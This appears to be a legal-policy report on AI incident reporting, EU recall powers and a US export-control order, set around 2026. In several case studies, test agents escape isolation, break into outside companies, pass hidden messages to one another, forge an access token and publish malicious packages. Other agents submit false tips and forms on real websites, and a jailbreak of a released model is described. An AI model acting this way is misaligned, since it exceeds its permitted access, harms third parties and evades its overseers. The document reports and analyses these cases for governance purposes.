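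A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are more common than disasters and often have the same causes, so people can learn from them before anyone gets hurt. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential near-miss reports from American pilots, who can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. The main laws on AI incidents mostly do not cover near misses.

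### Four reporting duties

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act covers incident reporting for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and Article 73 covers it for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The California and New York laws apply to frontier models.

| | EU Article 55 | EU Article 73 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The same | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Nearly the same as California |
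| Recipient | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
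| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | The same | Exempt from public-records requests | Similar to California |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by national law within the Act's limits | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Little practical effect before December 2027 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

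Article 73 has little effect for now because the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

The code of practice turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first report, which start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights;
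- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. A break-in may have a shorter deadline than a death because the intruder could still be inside the network. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so a provider that has not signed the code could argue that a break-in alone does not count as one.

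California's definition is much narrower. Under SB 53, for example, a developer whose frontier model's weights were stolen would have nothing to report until the theft led to death, injury or catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. That counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

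SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the report to include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use. Developers can send the report through a confidential channel at Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the penalty applies only to large frontier developers, and the state's attorney general enforces it.

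These definitions fit persuasion and synthetic media poorly. If a chatbot manipulated a user into suicide, the EU's definition would cover the death, and the mass spread of fake sexual images might count as a breach of fundamental rights or as harm to mental health. But Article 55 would not cover a small voice-cloning program. A campaign that shifted millions of voters by one point would be hard to report under any of the four laws, because nobody could identify the day it happened or the person it harmed.

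### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to find the answers to a cyber test. The test was meant to be isolated from the internet. There had been signs of trouble for two months, as OpenAI later set out in a technical report:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents exploit Artifactory, a program that supplies them with software packages, to reach the internet. At about this time, an internal team notices some disallowed access |
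| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the cyber test and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of Artifactory, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party |
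| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets for its users, and copied four private code repositories. They left messages for one another inside Artifactory. About 1,200 agents found these messages and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts at four other services.

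Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. But it had overlooked or underestimated several earlier near misses. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some early signals, and that its incident-response leaders had not grasped the significance of the message board in early July. A legal deadline would not have helped at that stage, because it starts only when a company knows it has an incident.

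No American law on AI incidents applied. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The state evidently did not consider that the agents had deceived OpenAI, though one could argue that they had, since one of them forged an access token to gain administrator rights. New York's law was not yet in force.

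Under the EU code, which OpenAI has signed, the company would have had until 25 July to report a serious cybersecurity breach discovered on 20 July. It is disputed whether this duty covered a test.

### Anthropic's search of its old tests

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began to search its own records for similar failures. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Six of them, in three incidents, had led to unauthorised access to real organisations. In each incident, Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment.

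In the first incident, the invented target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In each run, it recognised that the system was real but continued the attack.

In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. At first Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but it then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.

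In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic found all three by 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. Anthropic began its search because a different company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and without that attack the two organisations might never have known.

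First reports can also get the cause wrong. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the model's tendency to behave as its developer intends). On 9 September, it called the models' actions misaligned, though narrow in scope. Its researchers had edited a transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, and Mythos 5 still attacked. A wider search brought the number of incidents to four, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Such revisions are a good reason for the EU code to require updates and a final report, whereas SB 53 allows a developer to amend its first report but doesn't require it.

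SB 53 did not apply to Anthropic's incidents either, because they caused no death, injury or catastrophic damage. If the EU code's reporting duty extends to tests, its five-day period would have run from 24 July to 29 July. Anthropic's public account mentions notices to the affected organisations, its partner and PyPI, but none to a government.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) noted that Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also disclosed similar failures that summer. The AI Security Institute's case reveals another gap. These laws put the duty to report on developers, so a government body or contractor that loses control of someone else's model while testing it doesn't have to report it.

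### The false tip and the visa applications

Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes four kinds of less skilful behaviour on ordinary websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins.

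On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model used a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders to send a tip about a real homicide, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields blank.

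The police first learned of this when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic had discovered the incidents only in late September, according to a White House statement that IANS quoted. Most of the delay came before Anthropic detected the incidents, but it then took at least a week to tell the police.

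A test model had also submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic told the department on 8 October, and officials said they had processed none of the applications (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Anthropic published its report on 9 October.

SB 53 did not require a report of either case, because neither hurt anyone. The EU's categories also don't fit them well, and both victims were American public bodies. But the false tip was a near miss, because detectives might have wasted time on it or suspected an innocent person if the website had forwarded it.

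On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new federal unit that oversees AI, announced that companies must report and fix such incidents. It called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, according to Aydogan, but specified no penalty or means of enforcement. Like Executive Order 14409, the demand would need a statute to bind private companies, but developers are likely to comply anyway after June's export controls.

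### Whether harm in testing counts

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. This exclusion helps OpenAI with the unreleased research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, but less with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already released. GPT-5.6 Sol powered some of the agents, including one that ran code on a Hugging Face production worker. Anthropic's incidents also involved both released models and a research prototype.

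The Act's rules still apply to "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, so an accidental escape doesn't fit it well, even though the attack on a live company happened in real conditions.

The European Commission asked both companies for information in October and may take a different route. People familiar with the matter, cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act reaches that far. The exclusion looks strongest for a model that its developer never meant to sell, and weakest for one that customers were already using. The distinction makes little sense for victims, because a test model can do at least as much damage as a released one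 and usually runs with fewer safeguards.

California has no general exclusion for testing. Its report form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use, and only the deception category excludes certain evaluations. The summer's break-ins fell outside SB 53 because they did too little harm, whereas in the EU the dispute is mainly about where they happened.

### A break-in discovered at 09:00 on a Monday

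Suppose a large Californian developer has signed the EU code and sells a frontier model in Europe and the United States. At 09:00 on Monday 11 January 2027, its engineers discover that an agent running on this model escaped from a cyber test over the weekend, broke into a logistics company in Rotterdam and copied customer records, though nobody was hurt.

| Law | Deadline | Reason |
|---|---|---|
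| Article 55 and the code | Saturday 16 January | A serious cybersecurity breach has a five-day limit |
| Article 73 | None | A general-purpose model under test is not a high-risk system on the market |
| SB 53 | None | There is no injury, catastrophe or deception of the developer |
| RAISE Act | None | Its definition is nearly the same as California's |

If the model were unreleased, the developer's lawyers could argue that the EU deadline did not apply either. Reporting would still be sensible, because a late report could lead to a fine if the Commission disagreed, while a needless one would do little harm.

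It would make more difference if the agent had also fed false logs to the developer's monitoring system in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California's deadline would then be Tuesday 26 January. New York's would be 09:00 on Thursday 14 January if the developer recognised the problem at once, but a week later if its lawyers took a week to determine that the incident qualified.

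Now suppose the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted a hospital. The EU code would require a report by Wednesday 13 January. California would require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, by 09:00 on Tuesday 12 January if the developer had lost control of the model, a patient had been injured as a result and others were still in danger. But this 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and loss of control counts as one only once it has caused death or injury. A developer that found its agent in the hospital's network before anyone was hurt might therefore have no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone.

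None of the four laws requires the developer to tell the victim. In the original case, the Rotterdam company would learn of the break-in from its own security staff, or from the developer if it chose to tell the company. Under EU data protection law, the company would then generally have 72 hours to notify its regulator if the break-in was a breach of personal data. If the developer phoned at 10:00 on Monday, the company would have until 10:00 on Thursday.

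### Mandatory reporting and the power to investigate

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argues that voluntary reports have not been enough, and wants mandatory reporting, a power to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into how companies use models internally. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

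The 2026 cases partly support the voluntary approach. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed and embarrassing accounts within about a week of discovering the break-ins, though no American AI law required them to. But OpenAI published its account after Hugging Face had announced the attack, and Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure. Companies that did not check for break-ins, or found them and did not disclose them, would not appear in the public record.

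A duty to report would not by itself ensure that developers detect incidents. Under all these laws, the deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its agents badly gets a later deadline. A power to investigate would help more, because officials could ask for old logs and check whether anyone had searched them. Companies have begun to improve detection themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that recognises when a model is trying to escape a test or has unexpectedly reached the internet, blocks the action and alerts a person.

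If the definition of an incident is vague, companies may report too much. Only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed led to a break-in. If an automatic monitor flagged 1% of the runs, and the law required a report of every flag, officials would receive about 1,410 reports, of which at most six would describe a break-in. A few months after stricter EU data protection rules took effect in 2018, the UK regulator said that about a third of the roughly 500 calls it received each week were about breaches that did not need reporting. A reporting duty therefore needs a clear threshold. "Unauthorised access to a system outside the company" would have covered the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three incidents, but not failed attempts or harmless oddities. It would also have left out the false tip, which a separate, less urgent scheme for near misses could collect.

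Companies also worry that a report will become evidence against them. This gives their lawyers a reason to define incidents narrowly and to keep investigations under legal privilege, which can protect findings from disclosure in court. OpenAI's outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, were hired to help its lawyers. Aviation shows one way to reduce this conflict between reporting and liability. The US National Transportation Safety Board can investigate crashes and demand evidence, but federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue using other evidence. A similar rule for AI would make it safer for companies to report candidly, though it should not cover those that conceal an incident or destroy logs.

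Security details need more care, because a file of unpatched flaws would be a valuable target for attackers. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. For an emergency response, a first notice usually needs only the victim's name, the time of the attack and the access the agent obtained. The method can wait until engineers have repaired the flaw. California's exemption of incident reports from public-records requests also helps. But other developers can't learn from reports that reach only one office, so officials need to publish the cause once the flaw is fixed, keeping the victim anonymous where necessary.

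## The European Union's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

After a serious incident, officials may decide that repairing a filter is not enough. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to take a general-purpose model off the market. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which supervises these models. Providers of models released since 2 August 2025 have had duties under the Act from that date, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

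### Dialogue and requests for information

The AI Office usually starts with a technical compliance dialogue, in which its staff question a provider about how it assesses and reduces risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. If a provider stalls at this stage, it faces little more than a formal request.

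A case can also start with a tip. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk.

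The European Commission's first formal power, under Article 91 of the AI Act, is to request the documentation that the Act requires providers to keep, plus any other information it needs to check compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete reply. The provider must answer, and its lawyers may reply for it, but it remains responsible for what they send.

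### Evaluation by the AI Office or its experts

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may test a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can do so when the information it has received is not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level.

Under the procedural rules of July 2026, the European Commission can demand any access that the provider's own employees have, including access to the weights and the computers that host the model. It can also make the provider turn off logging of what the evaluators do, so that the provider doesn't learn the test questions. METR and Apollo Research, by contrast, have only the access that companies agree to give them.

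If the Commission appoints outside experts to evaluate a model, it must consider whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Most organisations that know how to test frontier models have worked with the companies that make them, so excluding every expert with such a contract would leave few candidates.

### Binding commitments

The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" before it uses any of these powers. If it does so before requesting measures, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make the commitments binding and close the case. For example, a provider might commit to letting only vetted customers use its model to write exploits until outside testers confirm that the provider has repaired a classifier. The Commission can reopen the case if the provider breaks its commitments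 or gave misleading information to get them accepted.

Many cases will probably end in a deal, because the provider avoids a fine and the Commission gets a result without having to defend it in court.

### What Article 93 allows

If there is no deal, the European Commission may request measures under Article 93 "where necessary and appropriate". The article lists three kinds of measure, with different conditions:

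| Paragraph | What the Commission may request | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| 93(1)(a) | Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU | None |
| 93(1)(b) | Measures to reduce a risk | An Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level" |
| 93(1)(c) | Restricting supply of the model, withdrawing it or recalling it | None |

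Read literally, Article 93 requires a full evaluation before the Commission can ask for a better filter, but not before it can ask for a recall. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the powers in Articles 91 to 93 as designed to escalate in sequence. Using them that way is sensible, but the text does not require it for a recall. Wilson Sonsini writes that the Commission may request a recall "in serious cases", and the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026) uses "in extreme cases", but neither phrase comes from Article 93.

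The main limit on this power is proportionality, a general principle of EU law that forbids officials to go further than their aim requires. If the Commission had never examined the model, it would struggle to show a judge why a milder measure was not enough. An incident report or a published jailbreak could provide the evidence instead, so a recall without an evaluation is possible but risky.

Article 93(1)(a) also leaves out Article 55, which sets the testing and reporting duties for models with systemic risk. If a provider neglects its cyber tests, the Commission can't just request compliance. It has to evaluate the model first, request a restriction or recall, or impose a fine directly.

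### If the provider refuses

The Commission can't switch a model off, and Article 93 does not let it order a cloud company to do so. It can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a requested measure. Under *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion. In setting the fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any promises the company made under a code of practice.

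A provider that earned more than this from a model in Europe might be tempted to pay the fine and keep selling. A daily penalty would remove the temptation, but it is unclear whether the Commission can impose one. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" where it explains how to set the amount, but it only gives the Commission the power to impose fines.

Providers have several rights of defence. Article 94 applies a rule from EU product law that gives a company at least ten working days to comment before officials impose a measure, unless the matter is too urgent. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider then gets access to the case file, although only named outside lawyers and experts may see most of the unredacted documents. The Commission generally has five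 years from the breach to impose a fine. Each new investigative step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years.

The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. It is less certain that a provider can challenge the Commission's request itself. EU courts review acts that have binding legal effects. The request probably qualifies because a provider can be fined for ignoring it, but the Commission could argue that a request is not an order. A lawsuit would not automatically suspend the measure, so the provider would also have to ask the court for temporary relief.

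### The emergency route

Article 5(3) of the procedural rules, in force since 10 August 2026, lets the Commission issue interim orders that can keep a model off the market in an emergency, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can issue one only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that on its face shows an infringement. A dangerous model whose provider has followed every rule would not meet the second condition.

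The Commission's power to order interim measures against general-purpose models may not survive a challenge in court. The AI Act doesn't provide for such measures. The Commission added them in an implementing regulation, based on articles that authorise it to set out how evaluations work and what safeguards apply in fining proceedings. A provider could argue that the Commission has given itself a power that the European Parliament and the member states never granted. Article 101 also doesn't list breach of an interim order as a ground for a fine, so the Commission might have to fine the provider for the underlying infringement instead.

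### National authorities and AI systems

National market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, have a different power over systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority with sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether the system complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority must require the company to fix, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can ban the system from the national market or recall it.

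The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, or 30 days for a practice that Article 5 bans, the measure counts as justified and the other member states must restrict the system too. If any of them objects, the Commission decides.

The Digital Omnibus moved supervision of many of the best-known AI products from national authorities to the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Office alone now supervises systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also developed the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and the courts. The Office also supervises systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

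| | General-purpose model | System from the model's own provider | Most other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The model behind a chatbot | The chatbot | A hospital assistant that a software firm built on the model |
| Who acts | Commission | AI Office | National authority |
| Form of a recall | Request | Order | Order, which the authority can follow with its own ban |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 7% or €35 million for banned practices, 3% or €15 million for most other breaches | The same |
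| Daily penalty | Unclear | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Depends on national law |

For the company with a turnover of €40 billion, the daily penalty could reach about €5.5 million. At that rate, the penalties would take 219 days to add up to the maximum fine for refusing to recall a model.

The AI Office therefore has more power over a chatbot than over the model inside it, but only if the chatbot breaks a rule for systems. Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the main requirements for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, the main rules for systems are the bans in Article 5 and the labelling duties in Article 50. A chatbot that writes exploits breaks neither, so the Commission would have to act against the model. Acting against the system works much better for undressing apps, and is also possible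 for chatbots that manipulate people in ways that cause significant harm.

### One model under both procedures

Suppose an American developer sells access to Larch, a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train. In early 2027, a jailbreak appears that lets anyone use Larch to attack hospital networks. A company in Ghent has also built a photo app on Larch that makes nude images of real people from ordinary pictures.

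The Commission deals with the jailbreak:

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 February | The Scientific Panel sends an alert, and the AI Office calls the developer |
| 8 February | The Commission requests the developer's safeguard tests, with a two-week deadline |
| 1 March | The tests leave doubts, so the Commission demands access to the model |
| Late March | Evaluators reproduce the attack |
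| Early April | In a structured dialogue, the developer refuses to limit Larch's coding functions |
| 12 April | The Commission announces that it plans to request a restriction and invites comments |
| 27 April | After ten working days for comments, it makes the request |
| 1 June | The developer has not complied, so the Commission sends preliminary findings |
| After 22 June | The Commission may impose a fine |

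The law fixes only the ten working days in April and the 21 days in June. The Commission could shorten the other periods, or issue an interim order in the first week if it already had evidence of an infringement. The case could have ended in April if the developer had offered good commitments then.

The Belgian authority finds on Monday 1 March that the app breaches Article 5 and gives the company until 22 March, the latest date allowed, to comply. The company does nothing, so on 23 March the authority bans the app in Belgium and notifies the other countries. Nobody objects by 22 April, so the app has to come off the market across the EU. Larch remains available to everyone else throughout. If the developer's own chatbot had made the images, the AI Office would have handled that case too.

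Neither procedure reaches beyond the EU. If the developer withdrew Larch from Europe, someone in another region could still use it to attack a hospital in Ghent.

### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first known use of these powers followed the break-ins during cyber tests in the summer of 2026. On 31 July, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that officials were already talking to both companies.

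On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told the Scientific Panel that the first formal requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Virkkunen named no companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Both had volunteered documents that the AI Office considered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report.

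Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. When Stanciuc reported this on 6 December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings, so the case was still at the Article 91 stage. Formal proceedings under the July rules would lead towards a fine, and nothing public suggests that the Commission is considering a recall.

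### Whether the research exemption applies

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8) of the Act, which excludes research and testing before release. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work, and called it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. His reading follows the wording closely, because the exclusion depends on when an activity takes place, not the harm it does. A recital supports it by excluding models that a company uses only for research before release.

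An unnamed Commission official took the opposite view, telling Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. However, Article 2(8) has no exception for escapes, only for planned trials in real-world conditions.

The Commission has better arguments in other provisions. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The duty to notify the Commission about the compute threshold can also begin before training ends. Parliament and the member states evidently meant some duties to begin before release.

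The exclusion ends at release, so the Commission's reading is stronger for the models customers were already using. It is much weaker for the research prototypes, because the duties in Article 55 fall on companies that place a model on the EU market. The Commission could still argue that a company's handling of its prototypes shows how badly it assesses the risks of the models it sells.

Timing could also help the companies. The break-ins took place between April and July 2026, before the Commission's power to fine took effect on 2 August. EU law bars retroactive penalties, so the Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the poor risk assessment continued after that date.

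A recall would do little about this kind of incident. Article 93(1)(c) concerns a model's availability on the market, so a developer could withdraw a model from every European customer and keep running the same cyber tests on it. The Commission could request better isolation of the tests as a measure to reduce risk under Article 93(1)(b), but only after it has evaluated the model.

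## Suspension under United States law: the 2026 export-control order

In June 2026 the US government got two AI models taken offline within hours by requiring an export licence for them, although it has no law written for recalling models. The European Commission has a written power to request a recall but had not used it by early December 2026.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, it received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad or sharing it with any foreign national, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched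 both models off for everyone.

The order was formally a licensing requirement rather than a ban. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic could apply for licences through an online portal, and the requirement would last until Commerce revised or withdrew it. But under one of the rules Lutnick cited, officials review applications with a presumption of denial. Anthropic had little hope of getting licences for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

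On 26 June, Lutnick wrote again that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He let the company supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed blocked until 30 June, when he lifted the requirement for both models. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if officials were worried about who had access, because they could vet a list of organisations but not the general public.

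### Two accounts of the jailbreak

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relates the fullest version of the government's account, which came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. He said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, showed officials a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and called the export controls a reluctant last resort. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

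Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and this had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. The statement did not mention that, in one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported this later in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

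Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model.

Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, not what a determined attacker might get from the same technique. But the government has apparently published no evidence of anything worse. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce, as S&P Global (2026) reported. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that they were extraordinarily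 strong. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's view of how serious the flaw was, but it does not settle whether the company refused a reasonable request to fix it.

The two sides may also have been applying different standards. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes controls on models that give adversaries something new, which is the marginal-risk argument again, from controls on any model with a sensitive capability. Anthropic's comparison tests nearly settle the matter under the first standard but are irrelevant under the second. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it.

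### The legal argument

To justify the order, Commerce has to show that it can impose a licence requirement by private letter, that at least one of the two legal grounds it cited covers these models, and that letting a foreigner use a model counts as an export.

The use of a private letter is the least controversial part of the order. BIS uses "is informed" letters to impose a licence requirement on a single company, with immediate effect and no public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The June order was new in its breadth, since it covered every foreign national in the world.

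Commerce's first legal ground was section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations (15 C.F.R. 744.22). It lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will be put to a military-intelligence use in China, Russia or a few other listed countries, or will reach one of their military-intelligence bodies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give this concern a factual basis. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* defines a military-intelligence use narrowly, as one that involves developing, making, operating or maintaining items on the US munitions list or certain other military lists, in support of a military-intelligence body. But Commerce does not have to show such a use if the risk is that a body such as the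 GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, will get the item. It could therefore argue that GRU officers might use Fable 5 to break into a hospital, without showing that any exploit was on a military list.

The order also covered a Canadian law firm and a Japanese bank, although neither country is listed. Commerce could reply that an officer can open an account from anywhere, and that the rule covers diversion as well as direct use. But the same is true of almost any online product, so this reading would leave the list of countries with little purpose.

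The second ground was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It provides for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The text in the U.S. Code gives "informing a person that a license is required" as an example, so Congress had such letters in mind. But the power covers only technology that officials have identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. Nothing public shows that these models, which had been on the market for three days, went through it. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on what basis he had bypassed this process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

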